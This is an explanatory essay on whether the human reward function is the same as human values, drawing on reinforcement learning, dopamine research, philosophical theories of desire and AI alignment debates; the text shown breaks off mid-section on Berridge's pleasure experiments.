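# Is the human reward function the same as human values?

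## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In theories of learning, a reward function is the rule that sets how good or bad each situation is for a learner at the moment it happens. Many neuroscientists think the human brain has inborn circuitry that works something like a reward function. They think this circuitry makes food rewarding to a hungry person and injury punishing, and that its signals shape what the person learns to seek and avoid. A person's values are, roughly, what they consider worth wanting or doing. Philosophers, neuroscientists and researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want) have asked whether a person's reward function and values are the same. If they are, anyone who knew what a person's brain rewards would also know what that person values.

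Suppose a woman has good reason to expect that a certain drug would feel better than anything else in her life, but she turns it down. She says she doesn't want her best hours to come from a drug. Her refusal may express her values, in which case she values something other than reward. Or she may be mistaken about her values, with squeamishness or upbringing keeping her from a drug that would give her more of what she fundamentally wants. To choose between these readings, we need to define "reward" and "values", because people use both words loosely.

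### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learners who improve by trial and error, guided by a score. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces it to Edward Thorndike's work in animal psychology. Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes and proposed that animals repeat acts that lead to pleasant outcomes and drop acts that lead to unpleasant ones. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned ideas of this kind into an algorithm, temporal-difference learning, which engineers still use.

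The score at each moment is the reward signal, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. A sensible learner cares about later rewards as well as the present one, but usually gives them less weight the further off they are. The sum of present and future rewards, weighted in this way, is the return:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a man sees a bakery, joins the queue and eats a pastry. Seeing the bakery and queuing each give him a reward of 0, and eating gives 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so his return when he sees the bakery is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

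He cannot add up rewards that have not arrived yet, so he needs a forecast. A learned forecast of return is called a value function, written $V$. In the example, the correct forecasts are 8.1 for seeing the shop, 9 for standing in the queue and 10 for eating. This technical sense of "value" resembles the moral sense of "values" only by accident. Value also differs from reward. Seeing the shop has a reward of 0 but a value of 8.1, while the last drink of a long evening may have a high reward but a low value because of the hangover that follows.

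Forecasts start out wrong, and the learner corrects them with the reward prediction error, the gap between what it predicted and what it then found:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the situation the learner has just left and $s'$ is the one it has entered. If the man's forecast for the shop front is 5, which is too low, and his forecast for the queue is already right at 9, then the error when he joins the queue is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 3.1. He then adds a fraction of the error to his forecast for the shop front. If the fraction is one half, the forecast rises from 5 to 6.55. On the next visit the error is 1.55 and the forecast rises to about 7.33, then to 7.71 on the visit after that, approaching 8.1. If he had started with a forecast of 12, the errors would have been negative and the forecast would have fallen towards 8.1. He corrects his forecast for the shop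 front while he is still in the queue, before he has tasted anything.

A beginner, whose forecasts are all 0, has his first error when he gets the pastry. On the second visit he also has one when he reaches the counter, because he now expects something good there, and on the third visit he has one when he joins the queue. With repeated visits, the error moves back from the reward to the earliest sign of it.

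Return matters in the example of the woman and the drug. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 10 now and −2 at every later step, while abstaining gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later costs add up to −18 and the return is −8, so a learner who cared only about reward would abstain. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later costs add up to only −2 and the return is 8, so the same learner would take the drug. A person's refusal of a ruinous drug is therefore no evidence that values differ from reward. The question of whether they differ arises only when taking the drug would give the higher return with every later cost included. The phrase "what a person's reward function rewards" is also ambiguous. It can mean momentary reward or, more charitably, return, which depends on a discount factor that the reward function does not supply.

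### The reward function in people

Programmers write the reward function of an artificial learner, but nobody wrote one for human beings, so the phrase needs a psychological meaning when applied to people. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin takes it to mean a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as good or bad for the purposes of learning. People are innately disposed to treat food, sex and some kinds of social contact as good, and injury and illness as bad. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships are excluded because people have to learn to value them. The definition is limited to innate dispositions because what a person has already learned to value also shapes what they learn next. Without that limit, the reward function would include everything the person has come to care about.

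There may be no single human reward function. Butlin points out that people seem to use several systems for learning what is good, which might have different reward functions, and that reinforcement learning might be a poor model of human choice. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, add that human reward has many components, changes over a lifetime, and depends heavily on the state of the body. Water, for example, is highly rewarding to someone thirsty but stops being rewarding once they have drunk enough. None of this rules out a reward function, which can take thirst and age as inputs, but it does mean that the claim equates a person's values with something complicated and mostly unknown.

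Much of the evidence that brains use something like this scheme comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger released by certain midbrain neurons. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported how these neurons behave in macaques. Dudhabhate and Costa recount that most of the neurons (55 to 80 per cent, depending on the experiment) fired more when the animal got an unexpected reward or saw a cue that predicted a reward. They fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived. This matches the pattern of $\delta$ in the formula above, and with training the burst moves from the reward to the cue, as it does for the man at the bakery. *Model of human cognition* (2025) lists several such matches, including that the burst grows with the size and probability of the reward.

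A later experiment tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns almost nothing about the light because the food is no surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, in effect supplying an artificial surprise, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

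On this account, dopamine carries the correction, not the reward or the value. A reward that a person fully expects is still a reward, even though the neurons' firing does not change. The popular picture of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical therefore confuses things that are distinct in the theory, though how pleasure relates to reward is a further question.

Researchers dispute how much of what dopamine does fits the account. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) confirms the classic pattern in rats that were learning to expect food pellets, but Dudhabhate and Costa cite the same study, which Costa also worked on, among those in which dopamine supports learning without reward. In mice, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports a second dopamine signal, in another part of the brain's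 striatum, that strengthens habits of pairing a sound with a movement, whether or not the pairing is rewarded. This signal could not by itself support reward-guided learning.

A more radical rival theory, ANCCR, holds that animals learn by looking backwards from a reward to its possible causes. In this theory, dopamine marks an event as a likely cause instead of conveying a prediction error, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains. One way to test the two theories is to give animals extra rewards and measure how fast they stop trusting an old cue. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened this trust more when they came unannounced than when another cue announced them, and took this as evidence for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that the animals may lump the two cues together, in which case the backward-looking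 theory predicts the same result. New evidence also supports forward-looking prediction. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, experimenters used light to stimulate one region of the striatum in mice, and the dopamine activity that followed had the form of a temporal-difference error.

Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to abandon it. This matters less for the question about values than it might seem. If values are what the reward function rewards, there has to be an inborn signal of good and bad that steers learning, but dopamine need not compute $\delta$ exactly. The larger gap in the evidence is that these experiments study animals learning about water and food pellets, and Mineault and colleagues find surprisingly little research on how the brain encodes its intrinsic rewards. Nobody can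 yet tell from a person's brain what it rewards while they are raising a child or writing a proof.

### Two senses of "human values"

The term "human values" is also unclear. In a 2022 online discussion, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what the questioner meant by it. It might mean everything a person wants or prefers, or it might mean what they would name if asked for their deepest values, perhaps after time to reflect or with more wisdom than they now have. Byrnes thought that most people use the term in the second sense, though he had heard at least a couple of alignment researchers use it in the first.

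The two senses call for different kinds of inquiry. What a person wants is a question about how the brain works. The answer to what they would endorse on reflection also depends partly on philosophy, because someone must decide which conditions of reflection count before anyone can work out what a human brain would arrive at under them.

A reply in the same discussion shows how much the senses can differ. Two brothers are addicted to cigarettes and both want to quit. One quits, and the other smokes until he dies. The brothers seem to have opposite values about smoking if we judge by what they do, but the same values if we judge by what they say they want. In response, the participant who had proposed defining human values by the states of the world that people tend to bring about conceded that "values" fits better with what people say they want.

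The woman who refuses the drug may still want it. In the broad sense, her values include both this desire and her reluctance, and her refusal shows only which was stronger that day. In the reflective sense, the desire may not be one of her values. The comparison with reward is interesting because of the reflective sense, so "values" without qualification will mean what a person would, on reflection, endorse as worth wanting or doing. This is not quite the same as what people say they value when asked, because people flatter themselves and some have never thought about it.

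### Identity, origin and target

People who link reward to values may be making any of three claims, and arguments about the subject often slide between them.

The identity claim is that a person's values are what their reward function rewards. Butlin comes close to it when he writes that the reward function describes his "most fundamental values", in the sense that he learned his other values from it and might have learned different ones in other circumstances. A defender of the identity claim can therefore argue that different learned values may serve the same fundamental ones. For example, a person may come to love either chess or football because both can bring company and success, which the reward function rewards.

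The weaker origin claim is that people learned their values under the influence of their reward function. Byrnes defends a strong version of it in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He argues that all human desires, including the desire for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, two evolutionarily old parts of the brain.

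The target claim holds that an AI serving a person should aim at what that person's reward function rewards. Butlin examines this proposal as one of several, since an AI could also aim at the person's choices, desires or considered judgments. Byrnes has put forward a different plan, which is to give an AI edited versions of human innate drives as its own. That AI would have something like human motives, whereas an AI built on the target claim would aim to produce human reward.

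The origin claim can be true when the identity and target claims are false. Imagine a girl whose brain rewards her parents' approval, and whose parents approve of honesty. She tells the truth, they are pleased, and over some years she becomes an honest person. As an adult she returns an overpayment that nobody would have noticed, and on reflection she is glad she did. The origin claim holds because her reward function helped make her honest. The identity claim is false of her because her reward function rewarded approval, not honesty, and she now endorses honesty even when no approval will follow. The target claim is also false, because an AI that aimed at what her reward function rewards could succeed by surrounding her with admirers, sincere or not, and would have no reason to help her be honest.

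In the 2022 discussion, Quintin Pope also argued that people with identical reward circuitry would still end up with very different values, because different strategies would have brought them reward in the past. If he is right, values also depend on a person's history, so they can vary while the reward function stays fixed, and the two cannot be identical. Someone who thinks they are identical has to answer that these people want the same things and differ only in how they get them. On this view, the honest woman still wants approval and has merely learned an unusually reliable way to get it. This is hard to reconcile with the overpayment that nobody would have noticed.

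One could also make the identity claim true by redefining reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) observes that theorists expect reward both to supply simple signals for learning and to be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. The theorists he calls nativists start from the learning signals and equate reward with inborn responses to things like food, sex and injury. Others start from the goals and equate reward with the satisfaction of whatever a person has come to want for its own sake, such as the flourishing of their children or a proof of the Goldbach conjecture. The goal-based usage makes the identity claim true by definition, so the claim is worth arguing about only in its nativist form. The goal-based usage also doesn't explain how people acquire such goals, and learning them seems to require some earlier standard of success. *Subjective functions*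 (2025) proposes a rule by which an agent generates its own objectives from the prediction errors it expects, but acknowledges that the rule is not yet a practical algorithm.

The claim does not follow from the reward hypothesis, Sutton's proposal that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify the conditions that goals must meet for this to hold. Even if a person's goals met all these conditions, that would show only that some signal fits those goals, and it might not be the signal that the person's brain produces.

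Values may match the value function, the learned forecast of reward, better than they match reward itself. The honest woman's brain may by now assign honesty a high value of its own. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying values with either expected value or intrinsic reward is incomplete.

### The argument against identity

The main argument against the identity claim, which follows, generalises from the example of the woman and the drug. It leaves out the drug's harmful after-effects, because they would give even a pure reward-seeker a reason to refuse it.

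1. If a person's values are what their reward function rewards, then that person, when well informed and reflecting without error, will endorse whichever option brings the higher return.
2. Some option would bring the person a higher return than the alternatives, even with all later costs and the satisfaction of refusing included. It might be a harmless drug, direct stimulation of the reward system (known as wireheading), or a profitable betrayal.
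3. Some people who understand this would refuse the option all the same.
4. Their refusal would survive reflection, and would not rest on a false belief, or on a fear or habit that they would disown.
5. So the values of these people are not what their reward function rewards.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise has opponents. A defender of the identity claim can argue against the second premise that no such option exists outside thought experiments. Real drugs wear off, a person under constant stimulation is helpless, and a clear conscience is itself rewarding, so refusing may bring more reward. But if every refusal counts as proof that refusing was more rewarding, no choice could count as evidence against the identity claim, and "reward" just means whatever the person chose. To avoid this, the defender needs a measure of reward that does not depend on the choice,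 and such measures are still crude for humans.

The third premise is about what people do, so surveys and experiments can provide evidence for or against it, though what people say about an imaginary machine may differ from what they would do in front of a real one. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, can accept that people refuse but reject the fourth premise. On this view, people refuse because they are attached to the life they know, and they would think otherwise if they had tried the alternative. But a highly rewarding drug also retrains the person who tries it, so their later approval may be a product of the drug and no better evidence of their values than their earlier refusal was.

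Learning theory offers accounts of how a mind trained by reward can come to refuse reward. If one of them is right, the third premise requires no unusual psychology. But these accounts neither support nor undermine the fourth premise, because training can produce a phobia as well as a considered commitment. To tell which of these the woman's refusal is, one has to ask whether she would stand by it after thinking it over.

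## The case for identifying values with the reward function

The case for the identity claim starts from the difference between inborn and learned values. A girl learns to love ice cream because it is sweet, and sweetness was good to her before she ever tried ice cream. If all her other learned values go back to inborn ones in the same way, everything she cares about grew out of a short list of things her brain treats as good or bad. This is the sense in which Butlin calls his reward function a description of his most fundamental values.

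The view is also simple, since it traces a person's many values to one source. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values have a "generative rational structure", which allows an observer to infer some of a person's values from others. For example, anyone who knows that a man values his daughter's health can guess that he values her vaccinations. A defender of the identity claim can suggest that the reward function supplies the most basic values in this structure. De Font-Reaulx's argument does not require that, however, since those values could themselves be learned.

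Theorists give reward two roles, supplying feedback for learning and defining what the learner should aim at. Butlin uses only the feedback role to explain what a reward function is in a person. The claim that human values are the reward function also requires reward to be the standard by which people judge what is worth wanting. In an artificial learner, reward has both roles because an engineer wrote the function to express what she wanted. Nobody wrote a person's reward function for that purpose, so the fact that it trains people does not show that it is also their standard.

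Alignment researchers sometimes use "reward function" to mean a numerical summary of a person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes both that such a summary is possible and that preferences adequately represent values. Butlin's claim is about the inborn disposition, which could exist even if a person's preferences couldn't be summarized numerically.

### Would a life of high reward be shallow?

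If the inborn rewards are food, sex, company and freedom from injury, a life rich in reward sounds comfortable but rather empty. Butlin takes this worry seriously. He supposes that people get high social reward only from real friendships and family ties. If so, a high-reward life would include good relationships as well as plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would be most likely to lack knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities.

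Butlin replies that these may be rewarding too. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that people are intrinsically motivated to learn, explore, play and achieve goals, meaning that they do these things for their own sake. Other researchers have proposed, as a partial explanation, that making progress in learning is itself a reward. If so, a high-reward life would include gaining knowledge and developing abilities. Butlin adds that further rewards might account for achievement and excellence.

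Experiments on animals lend this some support. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes a 1957 study in which William Dember and colleagues put rats in a figure-of-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look much the same to a moving rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which make a changing pattern. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, while rats that began with the vertical stripes rarely switched. When the choice was between horizontal stripes and plain walls, the rats moved towards the stripes, so they were not simply drawn to vertical lines. Dember's team proposed that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to.

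Barto puts curiosity of this kind in the primary reward function, the part that does not depend on learning, because animals show it without first associating it with food or any other biological need. He also thinks it makes sense that animals evolved to find gaining knowledge and skill rewarding, since both help them survive.

So Butlin's reply has independent evidence behind it, but it answers only part of the worry. A reward for progress in learning ends when progress stops. It can explain why a student enjoys mastering the violin, but it explains less well why a retired violinist who will never improve again still thinks it worthwhile to play well. It also wouldn't favour learning about the world over learning the levels of an endless computer game. A defender can add rewards for excellence and truth. But if they add a reward for everything people value, without separate evidence that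 the brain contains each one, the reward function becomes just a list of people's values.

### The reward theory of desire

Philosophers have a version of the idea that concerns desires. On a common view, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn objected with the case of a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but it seems wrong to say that he wants them on.

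Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) propose a different theory. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that Schroeder and Arpaly looked for what in the brain does what people ordinarily credit to desires, above all causing intentional action, and concluded that it is the reward system. On their theory, a person desires something intrinsically, or for its own sake, when their reward system treats it as a reward. A reward, in this technical sense, is whatever triggers reinforcement learning.

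Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. He takes a matching step backwards and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, it has treated the smile, or the approval it expresses, as a reward. On their theory, Juan therefore has an intrinsic desire for something like his partner's approval. He has this desire even while asleep, because it is a lasting arrangement of his reward system. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb wired to a switch, which is there whether or not the light is on.

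This account gives the identity claim a serious foundation because it ties desire to a mechanism that neuroscientists can study, so a person can be wrong about what they want. It also answers Quinn's example of the man with the radios. As Quinn describes him, the man has only a disposition to turn radios on, which on this account is not enough for a desire.

But the identity claim follows from the reward theory only with two further assumptions. The first is that all reward is inborn, which the theory's definition does not require. Pober explains that the theory can accommodate a desire to do one's duty, because a person with that desire will feel slightly better when they see signs that they are doing their duty. No one lists duty among the inborn rewards, so if the person learned to care about it, the reward theory can be true of them while the inborn version of the identity claim is false.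 The second assumption is that intrinsic desires are values. A smoker may want a cigarette for its own sake and still, on reflection, not think it worth wanting.

### From reward received to reward expected

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong states. The system tracks both received and expected reward. Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to received reward, while Pober ties it to expected reward.

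Pober introduces the difference with two invented characters. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he finds it far too sweet. If desire depends on the reward received, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Arpaly and Schroeder can soften this conclusion by saying that Marge wanted something that tastes like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a taste he wrongly believed the bar still had. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire at dinner and that Homer really did want the bar.

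His main argument, which does not depend on these intuitions, starts from the premise that desires cause people to try to get things. Desires must therefore be present before people get those things, but the response to received reward occurs only afterward. The expectation of reward occurs early enough, so if desires are states of the reward system at all, they should be identified with expected reward.

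Arpaly and Schroeder rejected this option, arguing that a prediction is true or false and a desire is neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, but call for different responses. If the day turns out overcast, the person should give up the belief, but the desire would give her a reason to switch on a weather-controlling machine if she had one. This shows that a desire can share its content with a prediction, but it is less convincing about the reward system, which corrects its expectations when they prove wrong, much as people correct beliefs.

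If Pober is right, the identity claim faces a problem. Expected reward is close to what the value function supplies, and a value function depends on a person's experience and can be wrong. Marge doesn't want frog legs, though her reward function rewards them, and Homer wants a chocolate bar that his reward function no longer rewards. Pober thinks that the two theories nearly agree about which things people desire, and that his leaves out only the few rewards that people have no idea they would like. Homer's case suggests that people can also desire things that their reward functions don't reward.

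A defender can answer that Homer and Marge were both mistaken about what would reward them. Homer loses interest after one bite and Marge keeps ordering frog legs, so their desires soon match what rewards them. Perhaps a person's values are what they would desire if all their expectations of reward were accurate. This is the best version of the identity claim to come out of the debate, because it allows for mistakes and so resembles the idea that values are what people would endorse on reflection.

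Reflection, however, is a different process from this kind of correction. Marge did not come to like frog legs by reflecting on them. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish an intellectual expectation, which is a belief, from the reward system's expectation, which people notice in signs like Homer's watering mouth. On Pober's theory, only the reward system's expectation counts as a desire. The woman who turns down the drug can therefore correctly believe that it would feel better than anything else in her life and still not desire it. Taking the drug would probably give her the missing expectation, but neither version of the reward theory explains why the desires the drug would train into her should count for more than the ones she has now.

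The two versions treat addiction differently. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain addiction by separating wanting from liking. Pober interprets their work to mean that an addict's reward system constantly overestimates how much reward the drug will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that part of the force behind the addict's behaviour does not come from desire, and that the addict is less to blame for it. On Pober's theory the overestimate is part of the desire, so this argument for leniency fails, though there may be others. Both versions are awkward for the identity claim. Reward received gives the more sensible account of what the addict values, because it leaves out the inflated craving, but it cannot explain why he acts. Expected reward explains why he acts, but it counts the craving among his values, which few people would do.

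### Where the reward comes from

All of this assumes that a person has a reward function that assigns definite rewards. In textbook diagrams, the learner acts on an environment, which sends back a reward as a video game awards points, but nothing in nature does this. Juechems and Summerfield observe in *Where does value come from?* that the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace reaches a person as a sensation, and the brain has to work out how good it is. They call this the reward paradox.

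Barto resolves it by redrawing the diagram so that the learner is only the part of an animal that learns from reward, and the rest of the animal belongs to the learner's environment. The "critic", which turns situations into reward signals, is in the animal's nervous system. A pat on the head or a drink of water when thirsty can trigger a reward signal. A thought or a memory can also trigger one, without any external stimulus.

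The claim that human values are the reward function means different things depending on where one draws the line between agent and environment. If the agent is the whole person, the function rewards things that happen to the person, such as meals and friendships, which people plausibly value. If the agent is a small component in the brain, it receives a signal, and the signal's source makes no difference to it. Butlin infers that brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life, and he considers this a reason for pessimism about reward functions as a guide. A commenter on the forum post *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* treats the agent as the small component when he writes that people who don't want to wirehead are "unaligned with their reward system".

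The claim that human values are the same as the reward function is easier to defend when applied to the whole person. Its defenders still have to explain why the reward function counts as rewarding a meal but not an electrical current, when both trigger the reward signal. They could say that evolution shaped the critic to respond to meals, but that appeals to the reward function's purpose rather than to what it actually rewards.

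According to *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025), the primary reward in food and drink comes from signals that arise after swallowing and reflect energy, nutrients and hydration, while earlier signals help the animal learn and plan. On that account, flavour would be a proxy for the primary reward, and a cook who cares about flavour for its own sake would value something other than that reward.

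### One reward function or several

Butlin doubts that people have a single reward function because there is evidence that they learn what is good through more than one system. For example, one system may build habits by repeating actions that were rewarded, while another plans by working out where an action will lead. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because two systems can learn in different ways from the same rewards.

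Some evidence suggests that the rewards themselves might differ. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, reports that largely distinct brain networks process positive and negative valence, or how pleasant and unpleasant things feel. A person can still weigh one against the other, so he prefers the term "common scale" to "common currency". O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, divides motivation among several loops between the frontal cortex and the striatum. One handles biologically or emotionally important outcomes, another handles plans for action, and a third handles overall usefulness.

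*Reward bases* proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by current need. If so, individual dopamine neurons should respond more to some types of reward than to others. The paper's reanalysis of recordings from a monkey found this pattern, with some neurons responding most to signs of food and others to signs of fluid. But the data came from one animal, and the neurons also tracked how much it valued each option overall. Juechems and Summerfield cite a similar finding to support the opposing view: some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, respond to the value of an offered drink regardless of its taste. Brains may well represent rewards separately at one stage and combine them at another.

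Whether having several reward systems matters depends on whether and how the brain combines their scores. Suppose one system scores dinner alone at 8 and dinner with a friend at 5, because the food at home is better, and another system, which responds to company, scores them at 1 and 5. With equal weights, dinner with the friend wins by 10 to 9. If the first system counts double, dinner alone wins by 17 to 15. If the brain always used the same weights, or changed them by a fixed rule, the combined score would be a single reward function, and values could be identified with it. If each system trains its own part of behaviour and nothing combines them, there is no fact about which dinner the person's reward function favours, even though the person may have a settled view about which is more worthwhile.

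### Hunger, age and conviction

Rewards also change with the state of the body. Barto describes a 1971 experiment by S. O. Mollenauer in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Hungry rats ran faster than well-fed ones. When she trained rats while they were hungry and then tested them when they were well fed, they slowed down at once, before they could have learned that the food was now less rewarding.

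Juechems and Summerfield draw on a theory that builds this dependence into the definition of reward. The body has setpoints, or desired levels, for things like food and water, and reward is the amount by which an event brings the body closer to them. With two needs, one simple measure of the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{(\text{shortage of food})^2 + (\text{shortage of water})^2}$$

and the reward is the distance before the event minus the distance after it. Take a woman who is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, so that $D$ is about 3.16. A glass that supplies one unit of water brings $D$ down to 2.24, a reward of about 0.9. A snack that supplies one unit of food would have brought it down only to 3, a reward of about 0.2. Her second glass is worth about 0.8 and her third about 0.4, and a fourth would take her past the setpoint and bring a negative reward. She cannot gain by making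 herself thirsty in order to enjoy drinking, because becoming thirsty costs her as much reward as the drink restores.

So far this helps the identity claim. The rewards vary from hour to hour, but the rule and the setpoints stay the same, so a defender can say that the woman values being fed and hydrated. This also fits with her still thinking clean water is worth having after her third glass. However, reward now measures her progress towards the state she values.

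Juechems and Summerfield extend the theory beyond the body. They suggest that people acquire new setpoints for such things as financial stability, professional status and moral worth. On this account, once a school student decides to become a lawyer, anything that brings her closer to that goal, such as passing her exams, is rewarding. The goal is not inborn, so counting it as part of her reward function means giving up the claim that human values are the same as an inborn reward function, while leaving it out means that her reward function omits much of what she cares about.

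The extension is still speculative. In one test, reported in *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues scanned the brains of people collecting lions and elephants for a virtual zoo. The zoo earned money according to whichever animal was scarcer, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Activity in one frontal area tracked how much each choice evened up the numbers, whatever the total. People's brains can evidently represent a gap between two quantities. But the experimenters had made balance profitable, so the result does not show that people have separate setpoints for wealth and moral worth.

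Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge other limits. Animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and they will drink saccharin, which has no nutritional value, so closing a gap cannot be the only thing that rewards them. Juechems and Summerfield also do not know where people's goals come from. If reward is progress towards a goal, it would be circular to say that people choose their goals for the reward. They suspect that the choice of goals is partly arbitrary, partly social, and connected to a person's sense of self.

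Their example of a hamburger raises a deeper difficulty. How rewarding the hamburger is depends on the eater's hunger, which Barto treats as part of the learner's environment. It may also be less rewarding to someone nervous about an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and Juechems and Summerfield find it harder to regard moods and moral attitudes as part of the environment. Barto's diagram can include them, because his internal environment contains memories and beliefs. But if the vegetarian's conviction helps determine how rewarding the hamburger is, her values are among the causes of her rewards, and nobody can infer her values from her rewards without already knowing some of them. Carruthers gives milder examples of the same influence, such as people enjoying a wine more when they expect it to be good.

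The invented example of Homer's chocolate bar adds the effect of age. As Homer got older, sweets became too sweet for him. If his values were the same as his reward function, this would mean his values had changed, even if a reward function can take age as an input. Most people would say that only his tastes had changed.

### From cause to what is valued

Suppose these problems can be solved and each person has one inborn reward function from which all their other values developed. That function would then be the person's "most fundamental values" in Butlin's sense. The identity claim would still require showing that what caused a person's values is also what the person values.

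The rule that a person really values whatever ultimately causes their values leads too far. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, study how evolutionary pressure could produce primary reward functions that lead to evolutionary success across different environments. If the rule held, people would really value reproductive success rather than reward, and a childless violinist would value descendants above all. A defender can reply that reward operates inside the person and natural selection does not. That is a good reason to treat the reward function as part of the person's psychology, but many parts of a person's psychology are not values.

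*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, the score that a learning process improves, from the target states that the learner comes to pursue. Reward could be the metric for human learning, while books, friends and justice are the targets. Identifying values with the reward function then means claiming that people value these targets only as ways of raising the score.

A man might come to love books because his grandmother read to him when he was small, and still read every evening fifty years after her death. Books are not an inborn reward on Butlin's list, but a grandmother's attention plausibly is. On the simplest learning account, his love of books should have faded after she died, so something must have sustained it. If he had learned to expect a reward of 8 from an evening with a book, the reward then dropped to zero, and each evening corrected half the error, his expectation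 would have fallen to 4, then 2, then 1.

One explanation is that reading brought other rewards. It satisfied his curiosity, and if progress in learning is rewarding, as Butlin suggests, reading has rewarded him steadily. This is probably true of many readers, so the fact that a value outlasts its first reward does not by itself refute the identity claim. Another explanation is that he has come to want books for their own sake. Pober notes that this can happen with cues that at first only predicted a reward, and cites the philosopher Peter Railton on how it happens.

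The two explanations differ over what the man would accept in exchange for his books. If he values them only for the reward, he should be willing to swap them for a puzzle game that satisfied his curiosity slightly better, and he should see no loss in the swap once he understood it. If he would refuse, and would want his grandchildren to have books even after his eyesight had failed and he got nothing more from them, then he values the books themselves. His reward function explains how he came to value them, which is all the origin claim requires. A defender could say that his refusal, or the thought of his grandchildren reading, is rewarding to him now. That may well be true, but perhaps only because he already cares about books.

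## Pleasure, reward and hedonistic utilitarianism

Many people conclude from thinking about pleasure that the human reward function is the same as human values. They assume that reward is what pleasure is in the brain, that pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake, and that it is the only thing worth having. If all three assumptions are right, a person who thought clearly would endorse whatever their brain rewards, because those things would give them pleasure.

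This reasoning combines three separate claims: reward is pleasure (a claim about the brain), people want only pleasure (a claim about motives), and only pleasure is good (a claim about value). Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, believed that pleasure is the only ultimate good but denied that people want nothing else. A moralist might believe that people want only pleasure and consider this a moral failing. If the signal that trains the brain turns out not to be pleasure, someone who cared only about pleasure would not care only about reward.

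The reasoning is also unclear about whose pleasure is good. A person's reward signal could at most be their own pleasure, but many people who believe only pleasure is good care about everyone's pleasure.

### Is reward the same as pleasure?

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed dividing reward into three parts. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* defines them as liking, the pleasure of a reward; wanting, the motivation to get it; and learning, the associations and predictions that come from past rewards. For example, someone might enjoy eating chocolate, want some when they see the box, and have learned which shop sells it. The three usually occur together, so researchers needed experiments to separate them.

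Animals cannot report pleasure, so Berridge inferred it from their facial reactions to taste. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that they once shared the common view that dopamine produces pleasure, so they expected rats to show less enjoyment of sweet tastes when a drug blocked dopamine. The drug made no difference. Berridge and his colleagues also studied rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two parts of the striatum. These rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord, yet they showed normal signs of liking when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths.

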